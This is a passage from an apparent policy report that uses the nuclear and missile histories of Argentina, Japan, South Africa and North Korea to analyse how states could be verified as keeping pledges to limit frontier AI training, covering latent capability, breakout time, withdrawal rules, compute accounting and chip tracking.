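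Brazil's better terms suggest that a state can gain by waiting, though the embargo almost halted work on Brazil's rocket while it waited. They also suggest that American officials did not consider it essential for a new member to give up its space launcher. An AI regime that wanted states to join early could promise them any better terms it later offered to others.

### What dismantling a programme can prove

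American officials did not trust Argentina's announcements, so they asked it to hand over the missile hardware. A president can reverse a decree in a day, but Argentina would have needed years and foreign suppliers to replace the engines and guidance systems. An AI regime could similarly ask a state to take apart a large computing cluster and return the chips while inspectors watched.

Giving up AI chips would be a greater sacrifice than giving up missile parts, because the state could no longer use the chips for permitted work. Argentina's X-ray machine and fuel mixer are a better comparison, because Argentina hoped to use them for civilian purposes. In March 1993, opposition politicians proposed keeping the fuel plant under international safeguards instead of destroying it. The equivalent for AI would be to leave the chips in place and monitor them.

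Engineers keep their expertise after their equipment is removed. In 1996, a Russian rocket launched a small Argentine satellite built by 20 engineers, most of whom had worked on the Condor. By 2008, Argentina was testing a new rocket, the Tronador, and the newspaper Perfil reported that former Condor engineers had returned from the United States to work on it. The project included a fuel plant at Falda del Carmen. None of this violated Argentina's promise, since the MTCR allows civilian rockets. A state that closed its frontier AI laboratory would likewise keep its researchers' expertise, which they could use to build permitted models or to restart the forbidden work.

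Argentina also could not take back what it had already exported. In August 1993, United Nations inspectors in Iraq found two rocket motors made at Falda del Carmen and three plants identical to the one there. Similarly, closing a data centre would not retrieve model weights that a developer had already sent abroad.

Argentine air force officers hid Condor II parts from their own government for months, so a head of government may sincerely pledge to renounce frontier AI development and be unable to carry out the pledge. The armed forces or a state-owned laboratory could keep chips or model weights that ministers believed had been given up.

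Argentina's decision is weak evidence that access would persuade a state with a successful AI programme to stop. The Condor II had never flown, and its foreign partners were leaving. Debt, American pressure and the dispute with the air force also pushed the government to abandon the missile, so we cannot tell how much it would have given up for membership alone. The government also did not think the missile was vital to national defence. When the defence minister announced the decree in May 1991, he said the project had made Argentina more vulnerable. A government that believed its security depended on frontier AI would probably want much more in return.

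The later record is somewhat more encouraging. Brazil moved ahead with its satellite launcher after 1995, but Argentina did not revive the Condor II. In 1998, Argentina announced plans for its own launcher, which would follow MTCR guidelines.

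## Japan and the capability that remains after a pledge

Unlike Argentina, which sent its missile parts abroad, Japan had no nuclear weapons to hand over when it renounced them. It has since acquired much of what it would need to make them, without breaking its promise. The NPT allows Japan to enrich uranium, separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel and employ people who could design a bomb, as long as inspectors can check that the material stays in civilian use.

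A state in this position has a latent capability, meaning it could quickly build what it has renounced. If its government keeps that ability deliberately, as insurance, it is hedging. A pledge to renounce frontier AI would leave many states with a latent capability, because the chips they kept for permitted work could also train a forbidden model.

### How Japan came to own so much plutonium

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. Three years later, the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Sato, announced that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Parliament endorsed these three non-nuclear principles in 1971. Sato's government also secretly studied acquiring nuclear weapons. Scholars working for the cabinet's research office reported in 1968 and 1970 that Japan could make a few plutonium bombs, but that doing so would be expensive, would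 isolate the country and would not make it much safer. In 1969, foreign ministry planners recommended forgoing nuclear weapons for the time being while keeping the economic and technical potential to make them.

Japan signed the NPT in February 1970 but did not ratify it until June 1976. Officials used part of the delay to make sure inspectors would treat Japan no more strictly than Western Europe. Some members of the governing party also disliked closing the nuclear option for good. By the end, officials worried that waiting longer would damage relations with the United States.

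Japan's next dispute was with the United States, over its first large plant for separating plutonium, at Tokai. The plant was almost ready to start in 1977 when President Jimmy Carter turned against the technology. Japan needed American consent to reprocess the fuel because it came from the United States. Japanese officials argued that a country that imported most of its energy had to reuse its fuel. In September, the two governments agreed that Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes of American-supplied fuel over two years. Japan later adopted a process that mixes the plutonium with uranium before turning it into powder, so anyone who wanted a bomb would have to separate the two again.

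A new agreement in 1988 replaced case-by-case American consent with advance approval for 30 years. It renewed automatically in 2018, and either government can now end it on six months' notice. The United States thus gave up most of its veto over the latent capability of an ally it trusted. A state that received AI chips on condition that the supplier approved each large job would probably bargain for the same kind of advance approval.

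Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Of this, 9.9 tonnes were in Japan, 21.7 in Britain and 12.8 in France. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so the plutonium in Japan alone would be enough for about 1,200 bombs. Germany, Belgium and Switzerland, which also have civilian nuclear industries and no nuclear weapons, reported almost none a year earlier. In June 2026, the IAEA concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use.

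### Insurance or energy policy

Some researchers think Japan keeps this capability on purpose. IRSEM, a French defence research institute, says Japan cultivates it and uses it for diplomatic leverage in its region. Vipin Narang's 2022 book on how states pursue nuclear weapons classes Japan as an "insurance hedger". The Arms Control Association's *Seeking the Bomb*, a review of the book, explains that such states face a serious threat but have a great power's formal promise of protection. They prepare so that they can build a weapon faster if a specific event occurs. For Japan and Germany, that event is abandonment by the United States, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. Narang distinguishes insurance hedgers from "technical hedgers" such as Argentina and Brazil, which have the technology but no pressing threat, and from "hard hedgers" such as Sweden and Switzerland,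 which were less close to the United States.

Hughes (2008) rejects the idea of a deliberate strategy, writing that the door to Japanese nuclear weapons "remains ajar, even if no one is leading Japan through it". Japan's plutonium could be a side effect of energy policy. Japanese power companies paid British and French plants to reprocess their spent fuel, expecting to use the plutonium in new reactors. Development of those reactors stalled, and most existing reactors shut down for years after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

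The recent figures fit the energy explanation fairly well. Japan's policy since 2018 has been to reduce the stock. In 2025 it separated no new plutonium, and its reactors used none. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Inventory and Inventory changes of Nuclear Material in Japan* lists the Tokai plant as under decommissioning and its much larger successor at Rokkasho as still under construction. The plutonium in Japan is also poor material for weapons. About two-thirds of it is made up of the isotopes that fission most easily, compared with over 90 per cent of weapons-grade plutonium, although the US Department of Energy concluded in 1997 that a state could still make bombs from such material.

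But these delays don't rule out hedging, because 9.9 tonnes is already far more than a first arsenal would need. The 1969 recommendation shows that at least some officials wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. Power companies may have wanted the programme for fuel, and diplomats for that option. Samuels and Schoff observe that the debate about nuclear weapons returns whenever Japan's surroundings become more dangerous, as they did after China's first test and the end of the Cold War.

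Japan's three non-nuclear principles came into question again under Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025. In Hiroshima the following August, she said her government "firmly maintains as a policy direction" the principles, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Vows to Maintain 3 Nonnuclear Principles*, but she would not say whether a review of Japan's security documents might change them. Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), which relays a Nikkei report, says she told parliament in October that there was "still room for discussion" about the wording. The government planned to finish the documents by the end of 2026.

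The dispute is mainly about letting American nuclear weapons into Japan. In a 2024 book, Takaichi wrote that Japan should keep its promises not to possess or produce nuclear weapons, but that a strict ban on bringing them in could become an obstacle in an extreme crisis (reported by the Saudi newspaper Okaz, August 2026). In *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, a column for China's state news agency, Lu (2026) treats changing that ban as a first step towards a Japanese bomb. Beijing has its own reasons for portraying Japan as a threat, and keeping the other two promises would still rule out a Japanese weapon. But a change of wording would alarm Japan's neighbours much less if Japan had no plutonium.

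### What researchers know about latency

Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002) uses hedging to explain why dozens of states did not acquire nuclear weapons, despite the fears of forecasters in the 1960s. In his account, many governments stopped pursuing the weapons without completely giving up the option of building them. If he is right, this latent capability helped restraint spread, because a government could give up the weapon without having to trust its neighbours forever.

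Researchers have struggled to measure latent nuclear capability. Sagan criticises loose claims about how many states could build a bomb, such as a 2005 Greenpeace statement that 35 to 40 countries could do so within months. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) uses a stricter test, counting a state as latent if it had a plant that could enrich uranium or separate plutonium, since getting this material is the hardest part of making a bomb. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 states passed the test, and ten of them went on to build nuclear weapons. These figures don't show how often states break a pledge, because 22 of the 31 built at least one plant partly for military purposes, so latency was often just a stage in a weapons programme.

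Fuhrmann and Tkach then examined military disputes from 1945 to 2000. A state with latent capability was nearly 40 per cent less likely to be the target of a dispute in a given year, other things being equal. Mehta and Whitlark (2017) used a different research design and concluded the opposite, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They found that latent states were not significantly less likely to be targets of violent disputes and were more likely to face American sanctions.

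Neither result settles whether latency itself makes a state safer, because states with these plants also differ from other states in wealth, alliances and enemies. Fuhrmann and Tkach's main measure also counts a laboratory that can separate a few grams of plutonium the same as an industrial plant, and laboratories make up about 40 per cent of the 241 facilities in their data.

In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann describes three ways in which latency could deter an attack. The attacker may fear that the victim will build nuclear weapons afterwards, that it will build them in time to retaliate, or that it already has one. An article in War on the Rocks gives North Korea as an example of the third. In the early 1990s the CIA thought there was an even chance that North Korea already had one or two weapons, which may have influenced American officials when they considered attacking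 it in 1994. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) thinks the strategy works best for a state that can make the material for a bomb, can convince others that it is not building one, and has a great deal at stake. He considers Japan, Germany and the Netherlands well placed to use it.

A state can also use latency to bargain. In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) argues that there is a "sweet spot" between too little capability and too much. A state with too little cannot credibly threaten to build a weapon, while a state with too much cannot credibly promise to stop, so others have no reason to offer concessions in return. Volpe tests this argument on Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran in his 2023 book. New Books Network's *Leveraging Latency*, an interview page about the book, places the sweet spot around the point where a state becomes able to make bomb material.

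In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader keeps sharing technology partly because the laggard could start racing again, so some latent capability helps sustain the deal. But Volpe's argument implies that if the leader shares unrestricted chips, each delivery makes the laggard's promise harder to believe.

### What would remain after an AI pledge

A state that stopped frontier training would probably keep buying chips for inference, and its stock would grow as more people used AI. These chips are the closest equivalent to Japan's plutonium. The state would also keep engineers, who could stay in practice by training smaller models and adapting foreign ones. It could also train a larger model on the text, images and scientific data collected for permitted ones.

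Published research would increase the state's latent capability even if the state did nothing. Stored plutonium slowly decays, but the same chips can produce a better model every year as training methods improve. If the state resumed development, downloaded open-weight models would let it start only a few months behind the frontier.

Fuhrmann's third kind of deterrence, doubt, would also be stronger with AI. North Korea had to test a bomb to prove that it had one, and instruments around the world detected the explosion. A trained model can be stored on a hard drive, and its owner can test it without anyone else noticing. Rivals might therefore suspect that any state with enough chips has a hidden frontier model, and they could respond by training their own.

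### Estimating breakout time

Breakout time for AI consists mainly of the time needed to get a large enough cluster of chips running and the time needed to complete the training run. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figures for the first of these. The fastest schedule for a planned gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, and the fastest completed build of a frontier facility took about four months. Epoch AI estimates about two years for the largest sites.

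The table combines these figures with the training speed assumed in earlier sections. Its larger site holds 500,000 H100-equivalents.

| The state's position when it decides to break out | Run the size of Grok 4's | Largest run of 2026, on trend |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 chips already running in one permitted cluster | 1 month | 5 months |
| 100,000 chips already running in one permitted cluster | 5 months | 2 years |
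| Must build the larger site, in 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| Must build the larger site, in 12 months | 13 months | 17 months |
| Must build the larger site, in 2 years | 25 months | 29 months |

These estimates are optimistic from the violator's point of view because they leave out experiments, failed runs and a team's inexperience at this scale. A state that still had to build would also need to have its chips already, because suppliers could stop deliveries as soon as they learned of the plan.

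A slow breakout could also leave a state well behind the leading developers. If they kept increasing the compute in their largest training runs fivefold a year, a state that took 17 months would finish with about a tenth of the compute they were using by then. A nuclear weapon built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, but an old frontier model loses much of its value when rivals have better ones. Latent capability therefore matters most if the leaders have stopped too, because a violator could then overtake everyone.

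### Leaving with the capability in hand

A state can use its latent capability without cheating if it withdraws first, as North Korea claimed to do in 2003. North Korea had joined the NPT in 1985. In March 1993, after inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, it gave notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

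That agreement collapsed in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced on 10 January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Finke reports that it blamed the withdrawal on hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. North Korea said that in 2003 it separated the plutonium from the roughly 8,000 spent fuel rods stored at Yongbyon. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

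The United Nations does not accept North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate, according to Finke, and the United States considers it in violation of the treaty. Their objections did not put the fuel rods back under inspection. North Korea had accumulated the material while it was a member, and the seals were already gone by the time other governments were arguing about whether it could leave.

An AI agreement would need a better exit rule, but Finke's proposal shows why a long notice period is hard to accept. He imagines that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training compute. An outsider then gets enough chips to reach the limit and starts building a data centre. The members must be able to leave in time to stay ahead, so he recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest data centre build took. This is fairly short, since only about 28 per cent of the 86 international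 agreements in a study he cites had shorter notice periods. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, he would include no right to withdraw.

Finke also wants the agreement to set out how it could be loosened or ended. Its members would create an organisation to propose "relaxation conditions" for raising the compute limit. If they still could not agree on any after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. Good conditions would reflect the real risk, be easy to verify and leave states enough control over their own decisions. Finke thinks expert agreement on safety would track the risk best but would be hard to define. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but does not depend on whether AI has become safer. It also gives developers who expect the limit to lapse a reason to prepare before it does, so latent capability would be greatest just before the agreement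 expired.

### Lengthening the time to break out

A longer notice period would help against a state whose chips are already running. With four months' notice, a state with 500,000 chips in one cluster would need five months to lawfully finish a run the size of Grok 4's, instead of one. But a state that still had to build a data centre could legally do so during the notice period, and if it could build in four months, the notice would not delay it at all. A year's notice would give other members more time to respond to either state, but they would also have to wait a year before they could lawfully respond to a threat from outside.

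Limits on cluster size would let a state keep the same number of chips while making them slower to misuse. If it had to divide 500,000 chips among 50 clusters, a single cluster would need about four years for a training run the size of Grok 4's. To go faster, the state would have to rewire its data centres or link them over slower connections. The limit would resemble Japan's practice of mixing plutonium with uranium, which leaves the material usable as fuel but adds a step before anyone could use it in a bomb. Most permitted users would be little affected, because they can run even very large models on much smaller groups of chips.

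Hosting a state's chips abroad would lengthen its breakout time the most, since it would have to build its own data centre and find new chips. Japan keeps 78 per cent of its separated plutonium abroad, though it does so because of reprocessing contracts, not as a safeguard. But a state with its chips abroad would depend on the host country and have no latent capability to bargain with.

Suppliers could also reserve the right to take chips back from a state that withdrew. In 2009, the UN Security Council encouraged nuclear exporters to demand a similar right, but such a right is hard to enforce against a government that refuses entry.

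A limit on cluster size combined with several months' notice looks like the best compromise for a state that wants to own its chips. The limit would mean that the state had to build a larger cluster before it could break out, and the notice would give others time to react. The combination would fail if inspectors could not tell how the chips were connected.

### Telling insurance from preparation

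Latent capability would look stabilising if states with large permitted data centres stayed below the limit after a supplier cut off their access or a rival moved ahead. Another reassuring sign would be that their neighbours did not respond by buying more chips than their own services needed. Research on nuclear latency mostly measures disputes and sanctions, so it cannot show whether a pledge would survive a supplier cut-off or a rival's advance.

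Steps that shorten breakout time without helping permitted users would be danger signs. A state might keep chips idle, bring them home from foreign hosts, or install fast connections between machines that only run finished models. Several of these steps shortly before an agreement expired would be especially worrying.

Even then, other governments would have to judge the explanation. Japan's plutonium stock at home grew by 1.3 tonnes in 2025 because finished fuel for two named reactors arrived from France. The increase looks suspicious without that context. The energy explanation will look stronger if those reactors use the fuel, and weaker if more fuel keeps arriving while they use none.

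## South Africa and proof that a declared programme is the whole programme

Inspectors had a harder task in South Africa than in Japan. Japan has reported its plutonium to them as the stock has grown, so they can compare each new figure with the last. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 after making highly enriched uranium without inspection for about ten years and using some of it in six nuclear bombs.

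A declaration is correct if everything on it exists in the stated amount. Inspectors can check this by weighing containers and analysing samples, but those tests cannot show that the declaration is complete, meaning that it omits nothing relevant. A state that had hidden enough uranium for two bombs could pass every test of what it had declared. A state that renounced frontier AI after training large models would raise the same doubt, because an accurate list of its data centres and models might omit an important one.

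### An arsenal South Africa did not have to declare

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon asked officials to look into dismantling the bombs. He approved their plan in principle in November and gave the written order on 26 February 1990. Stumpf (1995), who ran the country's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee in charge, says the military threat to South Africa had eased and political reform at home had made NPT membership worth having.

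South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. De Klerk later said that it had fully dismantled its weapons by then, but the last of their uranium reached the Atomic Energy Corporation only on the night of 5 September. The safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September, and South Africa submitted its first inventory on 30 October. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the inventory did not mention weapons. It did list a large stock of highly enriched uranium. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who later inspected the programme for the IAEA, says in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that outside observers correctly concluded that this material came from a weapons programme.

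South Africa was probably within its rights not to disclose its past weapons programme. Stumpf argues that the NPT applies only from the date a state joins, so a new member has to declare its nuclear material but not how it used that material before.

The IAEA's member states had asked the agency to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete, and inspectors arrived in November 1991. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (September 1992) reported that they had found no evidence of missing facilities or material.

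The inspectors had come close to the secret. Acting on information the agency had received, they visited Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari desert, and saw a corrugated metal building that their hosts said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. Stumpf later revealed that South Africa had put up a corrugated iron shed at the site in 1987 to cover one of two shafts for testing nuclear bombs. It was probably the same building. The inspectors reported no evidence of nuclear testing there, which was true, because South Africa had never used the shafts.

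De Klerk disclosed the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993. South Africa had completed six bombs and made the uranium core and some other parts for a seventh. A week before the speech, he had ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished on 23 March. Inspectors already in the country visited the main weapons sites on 25 March.

The inspectors' first report shows why checking nuclear material is not enough to describe a programme. As far as anyone has established, South Africa had declared the uranium from its bombs, yet the inspectors missed the factory, the test site's purpose and the bombs themselves.

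### Reconstructing what the plant had made

To check the uranium, the inspectors had to calculate how much the enrichment plant should have produced and compare that with the stock. Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. An enrichment plant divides natural uranium into a small amount of enriched uranium and a much larger amount of depleted uranium, known as tails. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so any that went in and is not in the tails should be in the enriched uranium, apart from small losses.

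The quantities in this example are invented, but the percentages for natural and depleted uranium are the real South African averages.

| | Uranium | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium fed in | 100,000 kg | 0.711% | 711 kg |
| Tails | 99,715 kg | 0.456% | 455 kg |
| Enriched uranium that should exist | 285 kg | 90% | 256 kg |
| Enriched uranium in the declared stock | 218 kg | 90% | 196 kg |
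| Gap | 67 kg | 90% | 60 kg |

An innocent measurement error could easily explain the gap, which is about enough for one South African bomb. The gap would disappear if the tails contained 0.516 per cent uranium-235 instead of 0.456. That is a difference of 0.06 percentage points, and South Africa put the uncertainty in its average at 0.071.

The real plant had the same problem on a larger scale. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, puts the tails at about 371,000 kg. At their average concentration, they contained some 1,690 kg of uranium-235, far more than the bomb material did. The operators had never measured the tails carefully because depleted uranium was worth so little, so the estimate of uranium-235 in the highly enriched product was uncertain by plus or minus 526 kg at 95 per cent confidence.

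South African officials said this uncertainty was more than five times the actual gap. Cochran inferred that the gap was probably between 88 and 105 kg, roughly enough for two bombs, though he allowed that it could be smaller. Tails averaging about 0.48 per cent would account for the whole gap. He warned that measuring the tails more accurately could just as easily widen the gap as close it.

The inspectors therefore made a second estimate, based on how the plant had run. They examined thousands of operating records, including logs of uranium going in and out, of which parts of the plant were working, and of electricity use since 1980. They looked most closely at periods when output had changed. For example, a runaway chemical reaction stopped the plant in August 1979, and it produced no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. For part of 1986 it made reactor fuel instead. The inspectors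 also had technical reports on how much uranium the process lost through chemical reactions.

In the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (September 1993), the inspectors said these explanations had greatly reduced the gap. They found it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have produced about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared. They also matched records of uranium sent to the bomb factory with records of its return, and compared serial numbers on surviving bomb parts with the factory's log books.

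There is good evidence that South Africa hid no large stock, but not proof. Sokolski writes in *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing* that analysts still disagree about whether to trust the official account or worry about the remaining discrepancies. But a gap in the accounts is weak evidence of cheating on its own. The United States cannot account for nearly six tonnes of its own military nuclear material, and its officials attribute most of this to poor measurement, waste and material stuck in pipes.

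According to Kelley, by the time *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) appeared, the agency had finished checking that the first inventory was correct. It did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

### Access beyond the legal minimum

The inspectors could not have done this with only the access the safeguards agreement guaranteed. Such agreements require a state to keep records for just five years, but many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s. The Atomic Energy Corporation first offered only operating records from the plant that had made the bomb uranium. When the inspectors said this was not enough, it added accounting records, electricity data and the history of its imports.

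South Africa also gave the agency a standing invitation to visit "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". This mattered most after the disclosure, because the bomb factory no longer held any uranium and ordinary safeguards would not have covered it. Kelley says officials granted every request to visit other industrial and scientific sites. There were two agreed exceptions. The inspectors could not investigate the programme's foreign suppliers, because their findings might have led to prosecutions of people and companies still in South Africa. They also could not ask about the military systems for delivering the bombs.

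North Korea submitted its first inventory in May 1992, while the inspectors were working in South Africa. It admitted to separating a very small amount of plutonium once. The IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times, and the plutonium did not match the waste that should have come from the same fuel. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. The agency then demanded a special inspection, its strongest legal tool, and on 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

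De Klerk made his disclosure twelve days later. Inspectors had found discrepancies in both countries, but South Africa supplied records that could explain them, while North Korea refused further access. The evidence against North Korea was also stronger from the start, because the samples directly contradicted its declaration.

Kelley says the IAEA has used special inspections so rarely that it has in practice given up the right to them. It prefers voluntary visits, which let both sides settle a question without a public confrontation. But a state can cooperate selectively, as South Africa did in 1992, when its officials opened every site the inspectors asked to see but kept the bombs secret.

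### A balance of computing power

No inspector appears to have tried a similar reconstruction of past AI training, so this method is based on analogy. An inspector would estimate the most computing a group of chips could have done, subtract the computing used for jobs the owner had declared, and ask the owner to explain the rest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state had 10,000 H100s for a year. If each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, they could have performed about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The state's records account for 95 per cent of this, and it says the chips were idle the rest of the time. The missing 5 per cent is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a sixteenth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run but six times the limit in the MIRI draft.

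Idle time and ordinary inference would be the equivalent of uranium tails in this balance. They could account for most of the computing capacity, and owners have little reason to measure them precisely. Inspectors would also have to estimate how fast the chips really worked. At the higher speed that Scher and colleagues assume, the same chips could have performed 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, leaving inspectors with much more computing to account for. A reconstruction could therefore reveal a very large hidden run on a modest cluster but would probably miss a run just above a low limit.

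### What evidence past training leaves

Inspectors would start from the number of chips purchased. Chips have serial numbers, and inspectors could compare the owner's invoices with the manufacturer's sales and with customs records. This check needs the kind of information about foreign suppliers that South Africa withheld. It would be weaker where smugglers had brought in chips and would miss chips that the state had rented abroad.

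Electricity and cooling records could show how heavily the chips had been used. The transformers and cooling equipment would remain at the site, and the power company would have its own copy of the meter readings, which the owner could not easily change. Hourly readings might help distinguish training, which keeps many chips busy day and night, from inference, which tends to rise and fall with demand. But owners could disguise the pattern by running both at once, and inspectors could not tell from the readings which model had been run.

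Job logs are the closest equivalent to the enrichment plant's operating records, since they list which program used which chips and for how long. They leave no physical trace, and an owner could edit or delete them. Forging them convincingly would take more work, because they would have to agree with electricity use, storage records, error reports and customers' bills. The inspectors in South Africa relied on the same kind of agreement between thousands of records, and they also received some of the paper originals. It is harder to tell when a digital log was written than a paper one, unless an outsider kept copies at the time.

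Staff interviews could explain gaps in the logs or reveal undeclared sites. Memories leave no physical trace, but payrolls and travel records could help inspectors find the right people to interview. The inspectors would need enough expertise to recognise an implausible answer. The IAEA had only one vetted weapons engineer for its work in South Africa, Kelley, who spent about 30 days in the field. Most people who know how to train frontier models work for the leading developers, and a state might not want a competitor's former employees questioning its engineers.

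Archived models could provide a check on the logs. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would have taken about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (invented numbers again). If the logs for that project showed five times as much, the owner would have to explain whether the rest went on failed runs, experiments or another model. If the model was much better than its recorded training could explain, inspectors might suspect unrecorded training or distillation. Inspectors could not tell from a disk holding an archived model how many other disks hold the same file.

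Nuclear work can leave unintended evidence, such as microscopic particles of enriched uranium that inspectors can find by wiping a wall, although this technique played almost no part in South Africa. A chip retains no comparable trace of the models trained on it.

### Why inspectors cannot count deleted weights

Uranium cannot be in a bomb and a storeroom at the same time, so inspectors could check South Africa's stock and conclude that the uranium it had sent to the bomb factory had come back. But an engineer can copy model weights without changing the original, so an inspector who finds the original learns nothing about copies.

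Destroying the original in front of witnesses would prove only that one disk no longer held the model. A copy could remain on another disk in a drawer or in a foreign data centre. Inspectors might find a copy by searching likely places and questioning staff, but if they found none, they could not tell whether the state had deleted every copy or hidden one.

South African officials destroyed most of the technical documents on their bomb designs before inspectors knew the documents existed, and nobody could prove that no copy had survived. This was tolerable because a design is of little use without highly enriched uranium, which inspectors could count. Missing copies of an AI model's weights would be more dangerous, since whoever has them does not need to train the model again.

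A pledge should therefore not depend on proof that a state has deleted its forbidden models. Other states would do better to assume that any such model it has trained still exists, and to monitor the chips that could run many copies of it or train it further.

### What a completeness check could establish

The most convincing finding would be that a state never had enough computing power for a forbidden run. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, for example, would need 1.7 years for a run the size of Grok 4's. If a state had owned a computer of that size for only a year and had nothing larger, inspectors could rule out such a run without reading job logs, provided they were confident that the state had no other chips at home or abroad.

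For a state with more chips, inspectors could establish that its declared history was consistent and set an upper limit on the amount of unexplained computing. They could not rule out that the state had stolen, bought or downloaded a model, because the training would have happened on someone else's chips.

Even this would take unusual cooperation, starting before the state signed. Kelley's first lesson from these inspections is that nobody should destroy evidence before it has been thoroughly analysed. Companies may routinely delete old logs to save storage, so a government considering a pledge would have to order them to keep everything relevant. It would also have to open sites that were not on its list, let inspectors speak to staff, and authorise suppliers, power companies and cloud providers to hand over their own records. The inspectors need to preserve the evidence too. In the late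 1990s, the IAEA lost its files on the daily work in South Africa, and when some were found in 2008, someone shredded them.

The terms of the pledge would affect how much a state risked by disclosing past training. South Africa built its bombs before it joined the NPT, so disclosing them did not expose it to a charge of violating the treaty. If a pledge punished earlier training, governments and companies would have a reason to erase the logs. They would have a reason to come forward if it forgave everything declared by a fixed date and treated anything discovered later as a violation.

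The remaining difficulty is speed. The inspectors needed 21 months to reach their main conclusion about South Africa's bomb uranium, even though they had extensive help and the plant had already closed. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would become about 17 times larger in that time. An AI agency would have to decide whether to admit the state, and perhaps start delivering chips to it, before it had finished reconstructing the state's past AI work.

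## Checking that permitted data centres stay within the pledge

After reconstructing a state's past AI work, inspectors have to keep checking the chips that its hospitals, companies and armed forces still use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this problem in two. Inspectors must account for the work done on every known chip and show that the state has no large hidden clusters. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit the weaker check, so perfect monitoring of known sites would achieve little if hidden ones were easy to build.

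Many of the technical proposals go back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which combines chip tracking, records kept by the chips and training logs that inspectors can partly re-run. Baker and colleagues extend this to six layers of checks: security features inside chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually catch violations on its own. Whistleblowing and interviews could start fairly soon, but a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve several open problems.

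### Tracking chips and looking for hidden sites

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises inspectors to track chips instead of searching for buildings. Any single building matters less as developers get better at spreading one training run over several sites. A registry like Belfield's would record each transfer of chips, and inspectors would count the chips at each data centre and use cameras and monitored gates to check that none left. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that inspectors could start counting chips within a year, but that remote location checks would take two to four years to develop.

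Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking could already keep new chips out of hidden sites, because so few factories make the chips. Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located the data centres holding only 15 per cent of all 20.2 million. A treaty registry is still only a proposal, but these figures suggest it would have some existing data to build on.

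Satellite searches already work for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer that found every data centre in his sample above 10 megawatts (roughly the size of a site with 10,000 H100s) but missed all four smaller ones. Large sites need distinctive cooling equipment, while a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind as a hospital or hotel.

Electricity records could help narrow the search. But between 335 and 1,325 known data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, and smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night.

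Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that they focused more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. One of the broadest, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, includes inspections of chip factories and data centres, satellite and aerial searches, monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers.

### Records that inspectors can re-run

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need evidence of what the chips have done. Under Shavit's plan, software built into each chip would pause the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The software would calculate a hash of that copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and store the hash where the owner could not edit it. The owner would keep the copied weights and a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings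 and intermediate weights.

An inspector would later read a hash from a chip and ask the owner for the matching weights and transcript. Re-running the whole job would take as much computing as the original, so the inspector would repeat randomly chosen segments on a separate computer. Even an honest owner's results are unlikely to match exactly, because large training runs are not perfectly reproducible. If the results matched closely, the transcript would probably be genuine, and the inspector could use it to calculate the run's training compute. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which additional tests would expose every false transcript.

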